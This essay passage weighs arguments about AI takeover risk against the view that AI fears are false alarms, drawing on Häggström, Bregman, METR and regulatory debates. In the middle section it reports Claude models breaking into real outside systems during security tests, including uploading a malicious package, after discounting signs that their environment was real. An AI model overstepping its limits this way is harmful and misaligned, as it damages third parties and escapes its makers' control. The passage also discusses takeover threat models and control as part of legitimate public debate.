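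The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives a more specific reason to doubt that people will stay in charge. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), a lecture that does not mention Norberg, Häggström (2025) uses chess as an example. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov launched a form of chess in which players could consult a computer. It stayed interesting while a human with a computer could beat a computer alone. By the late 2010s, players could hardly do better than copy the computer's moves, and interest collapsed. Häggström fears the same will happen in almost every part of society, because firms that keep people involved on principle will lose to firms that don't. On this account, people would lose control through the ordinary spread of a useful tool, the same process that Narayanan and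 Kapoor expect to keep them safe.

The lecture also in effect answers Norberg's chess episode. Häggström argues that AI doesn't have to beat people at everything to take power, only at enough of the skills that taking power requires, and he doesn't think those include tying a shoelace.

People can argue endlessly about which past cases AI should be compared with, and Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) complains that optimists appeal to history to avoid debating the merits. The argument that AI could take over can be made without any history. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defends a version with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI, which would greatly exceed people at virtually every mental task, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level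 of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had objected that a machine that clever could also reason about ethics, and so would give up a murderous goal. Häggström replies that the machine would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would switch to protecting nature only if that produced more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. A critic can attack either premise, or doubt that real AI systems have one fixed goal, but past false alarms don't help settle any of these points.

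### Who has predicted AI best

The argument from false alarms is about track records, and the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks these now favour the people who are worried. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) compares sceptics and worriers who have made predictions about AI itself. His example of a sceptic is the writer Ed Zitron, who declared in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million a year later. His example of a worrier is Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

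Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and then, in 2030, kills most of humanity. Häggström mentions a second ending, which goes considerably better. Bregman says the world is running five months ahead of the scenario, a judgement that comes from its own authors.

Bregman's comparison also has a selection problem, since he compares an exceptionally bad forecaster with an exceptionally good one. His figures for Zitron, 25 wrong predictions out of 26, come from the engineer Dan Luu. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu says that in 2022 he also checked well-known futurists' predictions and found them generally wrong. A broader comparison still supports Bregman. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts for the previous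 18 months. The general public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) all expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

These results are about what AI can do, and someone can predict that correctly but still be wrong about how it will affect us. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction overall, a point Kokotajlo has conceded. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeover. Zitron is also a poor stand-in for Norberg, who never said that AI would stop improving. Still, Bregman's evidence makes it harder to dismiss Musk's fear as science fiction.

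### What the models have done since 2018

When Norberg released "Killer Robots" in November 2018, the case for AI takeover was almost entirely theoretical. Its supporters relied on Turing, Wiener, thought experiments and a few laboratory failures, such as a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. The most impressive systems played board games. Norberg could fairly have said then that no machine had done anything like what Musk feared. Häggström cites later measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI. In 2019, the longest tasks AI could complete were ones that would take a human expert a few seconds. By early 2025, AI could complete tasks that would take an expert about an hour.

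There is now some direct evidence about AI risk. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given the models access to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything in these four cases.

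LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* lists incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, the code library RubyGems, and an Australian government health portal. It warns that European reporting rules could miss similar incidents.

Interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan disputes how much such incidents show. Some caution is warranted, because the models were doing what their testers had asked, but in the wrong place, and nothing in Anthropic's account resembles the killer robots of Norberg's episode. Still, the incidents are a small, real example of the problem Wiener described, since the models pursued their tasks when their makers would have wanted them to stop. Such cases make one step in the argument for AI takeover more believable, but leave open whether AI could carry out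 the remaining steps.

METR addressed that question in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

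The best current evidence supports Norberg's confidence about the present, but for a reason that may not last. About two weeks later, METR published another investigation of Anthropic. According to Bregman, it found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, we can't use past false alarms to predict how long they will stay that way.

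### The cost of restricting AI and the cost of waiting

Norberg's final claim is that acting on the alarm would do more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if nobody acts, *r* the share of that chance that a restriction removes, *H* the harm from a disaster, and *C* the cost of the restriction, including the benefits people go without. The restriction is worth having if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. A history of false alarms can lower our estimate of *p*, but it isn't evidence about *r*, *H* or *C*. A rule that makes companies report break-ins by their models is cheap and could be worthwhile even if *p* were one in a thousand, while a ban that foreign rivals ignored might not be worthwhile at one in ten.

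The formula also shows that cruder forms of the precautionary principle are wrong to ignore the harm restrictions can do. If *H* is extinction, the product is enormous for almost any *p* and *r*, and seems to justify almost anything. But restrictions can cause deaths too, as Norberg says of the rules against genetically modified crops, and some could make the danger worse.

Restricting new technology can do real harm. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds a pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, and argues that the resulting laws protect established firms and suppress experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) gives an example that supports Norberg's case better than most of his own. The American government once feared that encryption would help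 criminals, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that strict controls on AI would work. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously expensive but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the American government has done little of this so far.

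This is a good answer to the risk of criminals misusing AI, which their essay is mostly about, but a weaker one to the risk of AI takeover, where they rely on their earlier claim that control isn't very hard. METR's October review gives that claim little support, since it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limits.

Waiting to regulate also has risks. Skladany says in *Adaptive AI Laws* that lawmakers who act too early may discourage discovery, while those who wait too long may face harm already under way and new billionaires ready to capture the regulators. Dickinson's worry about established firms therefore applies to late laws as much as to early ones.

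Bailey wants AI companies to learn by trial and error, since nobody has the foresight to get everything right in advance. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* similarly advises governments to focus on a technology's effects rather than on broad fears about it. This is sensible for jobs and for chatbots' influence on the young, because governments can watch what happens and correct their mistakes, even if some people suffer in the meantime. Railways became safe through trial and error. But the method only works if someone survives the errors, and Norberg's own defence of experiments assumes a society that can withstand the failures.

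Häggström wants an emergency brake on only the most powerful AI systems, to give safety research time to catch up. He concedes that competition between companies and between the United States and China makes this difficult. Someone could agree with Norberg about every scare from the fork to the cash machine and still support the brake. Even people who think AI takeover quite likely might oppose it because they expect China or a rival company to keep developing such systems.
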